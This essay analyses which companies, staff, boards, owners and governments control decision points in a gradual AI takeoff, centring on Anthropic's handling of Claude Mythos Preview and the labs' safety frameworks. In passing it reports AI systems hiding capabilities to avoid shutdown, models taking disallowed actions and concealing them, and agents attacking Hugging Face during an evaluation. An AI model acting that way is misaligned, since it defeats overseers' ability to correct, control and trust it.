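# Who Controls the Decision Points in a Gradual AI Takeoff

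## Gradual takeoff and its decision points

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers usually call the start of that period artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the end superintelligence, and they have argued since at least 2008 about how long it will last. In a sudden takeoff, one project might go from AGI to superintelligence in days, before most of the world notices. In a gradual takeoff, AI passes through many intermediate systems over months or years. That should leave decision points, which are moments when a person or body could change the course of AI development by choosing differently.

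### The gradual picture

The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to a 2008 debate between two bloggers. Robin Hanson, an economist, expected AI to change the world over decades or longer, much as steam engines and railways did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, expected a burst lasting between a few hours and a few years.

People who expect a gradual takeoff now argue mostly from the work of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) made the idea measurable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output currently doubles about every 25 years, or grows roughly 3% a year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. So he expects the world economy to spend some time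 growing six or seven times as fast as it does today before growth reaches 100% a year.

The argument for a gradual takeoff is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse AGI would still be enormously useful, so it would already be transforming the economy and armies by the time AGI arrived. Christiano was not certain of this, and gave a sudden takeoff about a one in three chance.

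In an exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky granted that precursors always exist but denied that they need to matter. His examples were the almost critical nuclear pile that existed an hour before the first critical one, and chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of the human impact. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology, whereas companies select AI systems for usefulness and so will make the easy improvements early.

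Two of Yudkowsky's other objections bear more directly on who gets to act. Regulators can delay products such as self-driving cars for years, so economic statistics may barely move while AI capability rises inside laboratories. And an AI system that expects its operators to switch it off for being too capable has a reason to hide what it can do. In either case, smooth progress could look sudden to outsiders. Yudkowsky also sketched a case in which every decision is made inside one company: a developer puts a precursor to work on its own experiments, sees striking results, seriously debates alerting someone outside, and decides against it.

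Events up to the end of 2026 partly support each side. Useful intermediate systems exist and earn a great deal of money, as Christiano expected. But some of their largest effects have appeared first inside the companies that build them, and world output has not begun to grow at anything like the rate needed to double in four years. GDP is therefore a poor guide to when to act.

"Gradual" also says little about speed. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a 2023 essay on a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares the path to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point and still no place to ski. Davidson's model had AI going from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. Christiano's own expectations have shortened dramatically. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No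 Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Others are unconvinced, among them the technology writer Ramez Naam. (Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, gives a sceptic's view of the idea that AI will improve itself into a fast takeoff.)

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that this disagreement causes most of the remaining dispute over policy. She thinks many people who expect AGI within a few years remain calm because they also expect it to take a very long time to transform the physical world.

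### More chances, and nobody in charge of them

A gradual takeoff is preferable mainly because it lets people learn as it happens. They can see that something drastic is under way before it becomes catastrophic. They can test systems slightly below human level, watch how those systems fail, and bring governments in. In a sudden takeoff, they would have to prepare without any of this experience and get every technical detail right without a single trial.

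The drawback of a gradual takeoff is that no one is obviously in charge, whereas in a sudden one, whoever runs the first project is. Competition among companies and states determines most of the outcome. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes many opportunities to affect things but "no real locus of control". A visible warning doesn't guarantee a response, either. Yudkowsky's example was Covid, which arrived in fairly predictable waves while, by his account, drug regulators kept to their usual slow pace. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* mildly favors a gradual takeoff, as more likely on the whole to end well but not clearly safer. That seems about right, because intermediate systems create opportunities to act but don't ensure that anyone can use them.

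### One model and its decision points

Claude Mythos Preview is a good case to follow because its developer, Anthropic, published an unusually full account of what it decided and when. The account is in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model.

Developing a model starts with a large training run. Whoever commits the chips, money and staff can later let the run continue or stop it early. Anthropic continued training Mythos Preview after early signs suggested that it would have very strong general capabilities.

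The next step is internal use, also called internal deployment, in which the company that built the model puts it to work in-house, whether or not customers ever get it. Anthropic worried that this model might damage its own infrastructure, so for the first time it held a 24-hour alignment review before opening an early version to staff at large. Those 24 hours were the formal window for influencing the decision. The model passed, and widespread internal use began on 24 February 2026.

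Once a company is using a model internally, it also makes many small decisions about what the model may access. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging into its codebase. A company can hand permissions and research work to AI in this way, one sensible task at a time, without anyone meeting to decide whether to automate research, so this is probably the easiest decision point to miss.

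External release, which makes a model available to customers or the public, is the decision that outsiders know best. Testing showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. In April, Anthropic therefore gave it only to a few partners, for defensive security work. By then staff had been using versions of it for more than a month. Anthropic chose to restrict the release, although its safety framework (its published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides) did not require it.

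Another decision point comes when a model does something it should not. Someone has to decide whether to withdraw the model, restrict its permissions, or patch it and keep using it, and whether to tell anyone. Anthropic has reported rare cases of its models taking clearly disallowed actions, and even rarer cases in which a model seemed to hide what it had done.

The last decision is to begin the successor, which the existing model helps to build. Taken far enough, this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. Anthropic's framework sets a threshold at AI that compresses two years of progress into one. The company judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

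The six decision points are the training run, internal use, permissions and research work, release, incident response, and the successor model. They overlap in practice because a developer has several models at different stages at once, and some may involve less choice than they seem to.

### What it takes to control a decision point

An actor controls a decision point only if it knows the decision point exists, has the authority to choose, has the practical means to enforce its choice in time, and is willing to use them.

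Lack of knowledge is an obvious problem for outsiders, who could hardly have joined a 24-hour review they had not heard of. A company can lack knowledge too. Late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. Authority is separate from knowledge, since an engineer who watches a model misbehave may know more about it than anyone else and still have no right to switch it off.

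Control over a decision depends partly on speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions facing the pace of AI to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a full day to say hello. A legislature that needs a year to respond cannot in practice control a choice that a company makes in a day.

Willingness is the condition people most often leave out. Anthropic writes that one laboratory could pause alone immediately, and that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. So the company has the knowledge, authority and means to pause its own next training run, and has said under what circumstances it would be willing to. Its reason for not pausing alone is that doing so would mostly change who is in front. Whether one finds that reason persuasive or self-serving,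 a company that will use its power to pause only after rivals act has less control than its organisation chart suggests.

This test is related to, but narrower than, one in the academic literature. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A controller must be able to set and revise goals, and needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also needs enough capacity, including reaction time, to deal with obstacles, and subordinate parts whose goals do not conflict with those of the whole. Knowledge corresponds to sensing and practical means to capacity, but authority and willingness match less closely. The paper's most useful addition is that control is always relative to a particular actor and a particular level. For example, a developer can fully control the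 release of its own model while nobody controls the pace of the industry.

Control, the ability to act, also differs from oversight, the ability to watch, although laws and company policies often treat them as the same thing. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish the two mainly by timing and function. Control works before or during a system's operation and prevents failures. Oversight detects failures, repairs them afterwards, or creates incentives to avoid future ones. Oversight can help with prevention only if it connects to a control. For example, an alarm on a misbehaving model can help prevent harm only if someone who hears it can stop the model.

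Manheim and Homewood reserve "control" for operational measures and count policy and governance as oversight. That distinction suits supervising a single AI system, but for a whole takeoff it would by definition rule out control by governments. A regulator whose order stops a training run in time has controlled that decision, even if someone else carries out the shutdown.

### A ban that comes three months late

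Suppose a law lets a regulator ban any AI model it judges too dangerous. A developer finishes a model on 1 January and puts it to internal use the same day. The regulator hears of it on 1 April, when the developer announces a release date. (Existing law leaves room for delays of this kind.)

This regulator has complete authority, and suppose it is also willing to act and well staffed. It controls the release because it knows about it beforehand and can forbid it. It did not control the start of internal use, or the permissions and research work that the developer gave the model over the winter, because it learned of those decisions only after they were made. It can inspect the records and perhaps punish someone, which is oversight. It can also order the model switched off from April onwards, which is control, but only over what happens next.

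One widely used measure of AI progress is the length of software task, in human working time, that AI can complete (Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). It has been doubling about every four months, or growing roughly 70% every three months. Wiblin warns that the measure makes AI look more capable than it is, because it covers cleanly specified tasks and requires success only half the time.

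*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports another estimate, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities. METR thinks Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, the regulator's three months would bring six months of progress at the old pace, or roughly four to nine months across METR's range.

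A ban in April does not undo that work. The developer's systems already contain the code the model wrote, and its staff have the results of the model's experiments. If the successor's training run has begun, a ban on the old model may not cover it.

The natural fix is to require developers to notify the regulator before they start using a model internally. The regulator would then know about the model but would still need the means to act. If the developer allows one day for its own review, the regulator needs either staff who can assess a frontier model in a day or the legal power to make the developer wait. Someone would also have to be willing to block a model that had not yet harmed anyone.

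### The rival answers

There is no shortage of candidates for control. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field, lists AI companies and people within them, suppliers of chips and digital services, states, standard-setting bodies, international organisations and the public, each with its own levers. On the question of who could actually slow, redirect or stop a gradual takeoff, the main answers are these:

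- Company leaders and their safety staff decide, because they are in the room.
- Boards and owners decide in the end, because they can overrule or replace those leaders.
- The executive branch of government has the last word, through its emergency, security and purchasing powers.
- Legislatures can write binding decision points into law.
- Chip and cloud suppliers can stop a developer by withholding compute, the chips and data centres on which AI is trained and run.
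- Courts and insurers set the limits, by making some choices too expensive.

It is also possible that at some of these points nobody meets all four conditions.

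## The view that company leaders and safety staff decide

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, reaches every decision point before anyone else. Its leaders know when a training run is about to start because they are paying for it. Its researchers learn what a model can do weeks or months before customers do. Leaders and staff need no outsider's permission for most decisions about a model.

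In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who told her that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. People in and around the companies are arguing about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. These are two of the most important choices in a takeoff, and most of the world can't see the models involved.

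Leaders can also act quickly. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next generation of models, stopped general releases of new frontier models, and begun moving more than 100 people to safety work. No legislature, regulator or court took part. For that decision, at least, one company had the knowledge, authority, means and willingness to act.

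### Who signs

Most of the rules about who decides are in the developers' safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what these documents share, including conditions for halting deployment and for halting development, a timetable for testing, and some arrangement for accountability. The sign-off rules differ between companies.

At Anthropic the central document is a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, in-house experts assess the risks and draft the report, and other staff criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment go ahead. After approving the report, they inform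 the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The board and trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already create.

The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving development and deployment decisions, which on paper amounts to a veto. But the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. Everyone else on the safety side advises, by supplying evidence and criticism.

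The timetable also lets the chief executive and the officer decide before outside reviewers comment. Anthropic can start using a model internally between Risk Reports and explain the decision in the next one. If it judges that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Outside reviewers, where the policy calls for them, receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have another 30 days to comment.

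OpenAI separates advice from decision more sharply. Staff report on a model's capabilities and its safeguards separately. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews both reports, judges how much risk remains, and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leadership can approve or reject this recommendation, so the group has no veto. A board committee oversees leadership's decision. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

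OpenAI's framework prohibits releasing a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks, and it requires sufficient safeguards for a model that reaches "Critical" even during development. But leadership has the final say within the company on what counts as sufficient.

Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. Under the 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches one of the listed danger levels needs a safety case, a written argument that its risks are acceptable. The company can't release the model generally until a corporate governance body, such as its AGI Safety Council, finds the case adequate. The September 2025 version extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Such a council can refuse approval, which makes it stronger than OpenAI's advisory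 group, but its members are still the company's own people.

None of the three frameworks gives an ordinary safety researcher the right to stop a model. Leaders also control how the company organises its safety work. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denies this and says that its research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Nobody disputes that different senior people are now responsible for different risks. This may work well, since an analyst who sits beside the engineers can be harder to ignore than a central office that files warnings. But it may also make a warning easier to overrule if nobody below the head of safety is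 responsible for considering all the risks together.

### Restraint in practice

Company leaders have used their authority to exercise restraint several times in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted access to its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, through a programme named Project Glasswing, and so gave up general sales of it. On 9 June the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. The restriction therefore delayed general access to this level of capability by about two months. The delay gave defenders a head start but did little to slow development, because Anthropic's own staff could still use the model.

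OpenAI slowed its next model in early August, after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached the "Critical" threshold. The Next Web notes that the company has not said who made that decision. It is therefore hard to tell whether the safety staff forced it, recommended it, or only supplied the test results.

Anthropic's measures of November 2026 went further. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, gives the terms:

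- Pretraining of the next generation, the first stage of training, moves from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models.
- General release of new frontier models stops until Anthropic has better classifiers, the programs that detect attempted misuse.
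- More than 100 technical staff, among them several of the most senior people working on capabilities, move to alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens had already moved.

The six-week training delay is a real setback for Anthropic. Amodei says that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. If METR is right that Anthropic is moving at double speed, six weeks is also worth about twelve weeks of progress at the old pace. No incident forced the decision, and investors did not seem to mind it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% that day. A newly listed share can move for many reasons in one day, but the rise is at least some evidence against the idea that investors always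 punish caution.

The 14-day wait is longer than the one-day review that Mythos Preview went through before its wide internal use, but it covers only research on future models, not other internal work. Anthropic also judges for itself which models advance the frontier. Amodei calls the wait an experiment that may grow longer, but because it is voluntary, he could also shorten it.

The pause in releases does the least to slow a takeoff, because the company can keep using the models itself. Anthropic accepts the general point, and its spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

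### Employees as a separate force

Staff and executives do not always want the same thing. Many of the employees who spoke to Mills no longer believed that their companies could safely release the strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Several said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared that their leaders would choose profit over safety. Mills's two dozen sources are among the few people who have seen these systems, but they chose to talk to a reporter and are not a representative sample of two large companies.

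Employees have also acted in public. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company staff published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems design, code and test new AI systems. Their appeal to the government suggests that they doubted their own chief executives could solve the problem.

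The letter may have influenced at least one chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published that September, Amodei took the letter's title as his own goal and linked to it. But he gave different reasons, so he might well have written the same essay without the letter. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation.

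Resignation demands more of staff than other forms of pressure, and it has a poor record. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on the alignment of superhuman AI, left in 2024 and has accused the company of neglecting safety for the sake of shiny products. In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety back into research, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. Its ethics lead and chief futurist have also gone. The Next Web counts three safety structures that OpenAI has dismantled, although OpenAI disputes the latest case. People who resign can speak more freely, but they lose access to the models and a say in the next decision. Threatening to leave together is much more powerful, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023, but they used the threat to help bring back their dismissed chief executive, Sam Altman, and not to slow the company.

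Employees who stay can report a breach of the rules. Under Anthropic's policy, they may report anonymously, and at least one person who can receive reports must be an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command. The board receives quarterly updates and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises not to retaliate, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. But an employee who thinks the company is following a policy that is too weak has no breach to report.

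In his 2025 essay *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imagined a developer where about ten employees worry a great deal about losing control of AI but the leaders worry little. The ten could not make the company slow down, but they could install safeguards that need few resources and don't get in their colleagues' way. They could also collect evidence of dangerous behaviour that might persuade the leadership or the outside world. This could prevent a disaster if such safeguards are enough. If the only adequate response is to stop, the ten employees still need someone with more authority to agree.

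### How the promise to pause changed

The leaders who sign off under these frameworks also help to write them. Anthropic's framework has had nine versions since September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version firmly committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

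Later versions softened this in steps. In October 2024, Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but made its tests and security requirements less prescriptive. The 2025 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* also said that if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the company would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied the security standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many users tricking a model into helping them, and that few employees were in a position to steal one. That may be right, but a requirement does not tightly bind a company that can narrow it the week before it applies.

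The version of 24 February 2026 dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Its reason is that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. Two conditional duties to delay remain, both for models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research:

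- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

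Neither duty applies when several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless. A dangerous race would look like this, and the current situation may not be far from it, given Amodei's description of how close the companies are. Anthropic can still pause in these circumstances, as it said explicitly in its April revision (Anthropic, 2026), but that freedom is much weaker than a promise to pause.

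Anthropic also changed the threshold in July, specifying that it would not count as crossed if the overall pace of research was steady or slowing, even if AI was making research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway improvement, and that a steady pace might simply continue. This makes some sense, but it also means that a company could depend heavily on AI for its progress and remain below the threshold.

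Outside reviewers then disagreed with Anthropic about whether it had reached its early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, in an amendment to its share prospectus quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The company based this judgement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had judged with some uncertainty that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. Crossing it does not by itself stop any work, but is supposed to tell the company when to be more careful. The two statements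 are compatible, but they show how much judgement goes into deciding whether the threshold has been crossed.

OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might "adjust" its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

A conditional promise could still be the more honest one. A company that would never pause alone does no good by promising to, and outsiders who believe the promise may prepare less. But without that promise, employees lose a written commitment to hold their leaders to. The remaining duties would also be hard to keep. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which Anthropic has a two-month lead and a model that it cannot show to be safe. The company loses perhaps $2 billion of its valuation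 for each day of delay, or about $120 billion if the delay lasts for the whole lead. Its staff probably try the cheapest fixes first and stop training only later. The figures are guesses, but the scenario would test willingness to delay much harder than November's delay did, because that delay had a planned length and Anthropic was not dealing with a failing model.

### Whether restraint spreads

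Developers answer the charge that rivals will press on by arguing that a company that leads the field can pull the others towards better practice, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that rivals adopt safety techniques once someone has published them. Good researchers also prefer responsible employers, so he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

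Some evidence suggests that safety practices spread between developers. Several now have frameworks like the one Anthropic published in 2023, and GovAI says these frameworks provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI has recently adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Altman has endorsed his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's example may have contributed to these decisions, but the Hugging Face attack also gave OpenAI reasons of its own.

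Amodei admits that the strategy involves a tension, because a company has more influence over the others when it is ahead, but being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example draws other companies into the race to superintelligence as well as the race for better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's standard of safety woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can still set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes. If so, the need to set an example is a weak reason to stay in front.

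The practices that have clearly spread, such as publishing a framework, take away little of a company's lead. Delaying a training run takes away much more, and in the first week of December it was too early to know whether anyone would copy Anthropic. Constantin notes that the day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited AI self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models. The leaders also can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need the government's support.

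## The view that boards and owners can overrule them

The board of directors can dismiss a chief executive on the same day that he or she approves a model. It also appoints the chief executive and can order management to delay a training run, a release or almost anything else. The owners elect the directors and can replace them. A board needs no new law to act, and it can see confidential documents by asking for them.

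At two developers, the founders also designed the board to put safety above profit. OpenAI placed its for-profit arm under the board of a non-profit, whose duty was to humanity, not investors. Anthropic gave most of its board seats to directors chosen by a trust whose members own no shares. In principle, these directors can turn down revenue that ordinary shareholders would want.

### OpenAI, November 2023

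On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chair of the board, and he resigned within hours. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board, learned of the dismissal just before the public did. Investors and executives pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, but the directors refused and on Sunday night appointed their second interim chief executive in three days.

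Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. On Monday, OpenAI's staff published a letter demanding that the whole board resign and reinstate both men. The signatories threatened to join the new team and said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees soon signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal the previous Friday. Late on Tuesday, the company announced that Altman would return under a new board, which kept only one of the four directors who had dismissed him.

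The board had the authority to dismiss Altman and was willing to use it on the Friday, but it lacked the practical means to make the decision last. The staff had most of the company's know-how, and Microsoft had the computing power and was ready to employ them. The directors could either reverse their decision or see the same people do the same work at a company with no non-profit board. One director, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. That might be true if destroying the company would have stopped the work, but given Microsoft's offer, the work would probably have continued.

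The board was poorly informed too. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. They also badly misjudged their employees, who had money at stake as well as loyalty. A planned sale of staff shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have wiped out most of that value.

This episode is only a partial guide to how a dispute over AI safety would go. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. The directors were also trying to remove a popular chief executive with almost no public explanation. A board that ordered a six-week delay to one model, and published an alarming test result as its reason, might meet much less resistance. But if the chief executive refused, the board would again have to threaten dismissal,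 which failed in 2023.

### OpenAI since the recapitalisation

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27% after the change, but only the foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors.

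The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to block the recapitalisation, and they used that position to obtain conditions:

- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation's board, can require changes to safety procedures. It can go as far as halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
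- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.
- Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors, Kolter included, who were not also directors of the company.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who reportedly wants a pause in AI development, joined the foundation's board in September 2026. He now has a vote on the body that can replace OpenAI's directors. He also attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

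These powers are stronger than anything the 2023 board had in writing. Their main weakness is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the arrangement is better than earlier proposals, which would have mainly left the non-profit to hand out grants. But she also says of directors with both roles that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

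The committee also has no explicit power to halt internal use, only releases. None of the conditions prevents the staff from threatening to leave together, which is what defeated the board in 2023.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who elect and can remove four of the company's seven directors. The trustees hold no equity, serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. In late October 2026 the trust had four trustees: Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

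The trust cannot stop a model directly. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the company's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and they can replace directors who won't act. The new directors would then have to instruct or replace the chief executive. That could work over a few months, but it is far too slow for a decision the company makes in a day.

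Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that investors had bought 1.127 billion ordinary shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in total. The trust still fills four board seats, but the listing changed who fills the other three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that common shareholders had previously elected two directors (Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president) and investors with voting preferred shares had elected one. Now the seven co-founders choose all three. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company they own holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues.

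*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Their votes matter only if the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, in which case the special share follows the split among the ordinary shares.

The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is also less secure than it looks. One of the four belongs to a "designated" director. If the trust tries to fill that seat, or to remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules usually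 require such a committee to be independent, but exempt companies with a controlling shareholder. If the trust tried to remove the designated director and employees voted to keep them, that director and the founders' three directors would have four votes out of seven. Mowshowitz may have a case like this in mind when he writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The board also had an empty seat, because one of the trust's directors resigned in May and the trust had still not replaced him in late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Under the charter that applied before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the new charter keeps that rule and the seat stays empty, a proposal to delay a training run could split the board evenly, and Amodei would decide it.

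Abolishing the trust would be hard. Before the listing, converting its special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholder. But loops suspected that the trust agreement, which was unpublished in early October, contained some way for shareholders to dissolve the trust. The trust, whose share has no expiry date, should become stronger with time because the founders' share will eventually disappear. This happens once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in their voting company for a period of 90 days, and a gradual takeoff may well be over before then.

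### Founders and investors as owners

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no comparable trust or foundation, and their founders hold most of the power that owners have. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. They handed over daily management in 2019, but as owners they could still overrule the people who run the company and its AI lab, Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chairman, has about three-fifths of its votes, so the other shareholders combined cannot outvote him. SpaceX has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put Elon Musk's holding in SpaceX at about 50% in June. Even if each share carried only one vote, almost every other owner would have to vote against him to overrule him.

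Founder control can help safety, because a founder whom investors can't dismiss is freer to postpone a profitable model. Anthropic's founders had that protection when Amodei announced the delay to the company's next training run. But the same protection applies if a founder decides to hurry. The view that owners can overrule the chief executive has little meaning at Meta and SpaceX, where the chief executive is the dominant owner. Founder control is also becoming normal. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, which usually keeps most of the votes with founders.

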